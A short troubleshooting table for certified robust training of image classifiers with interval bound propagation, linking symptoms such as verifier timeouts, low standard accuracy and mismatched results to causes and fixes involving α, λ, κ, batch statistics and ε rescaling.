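| Good accuracy under attack, but many verifier timeouts | Too little IBP in the loss | Raise α or λ |
| Few undecided images, but low standard accuracy | Too much IBP in the loss | Lower α or λ, or raise the final κ |
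| Results change when a batch is split to save memory | Batch statistics computed on the parts | Compute the statistics on the whole batch |
| Results far from the published ones with the same settings | ε not rescaled along with the pixels | Divide ε by the normalization constant |
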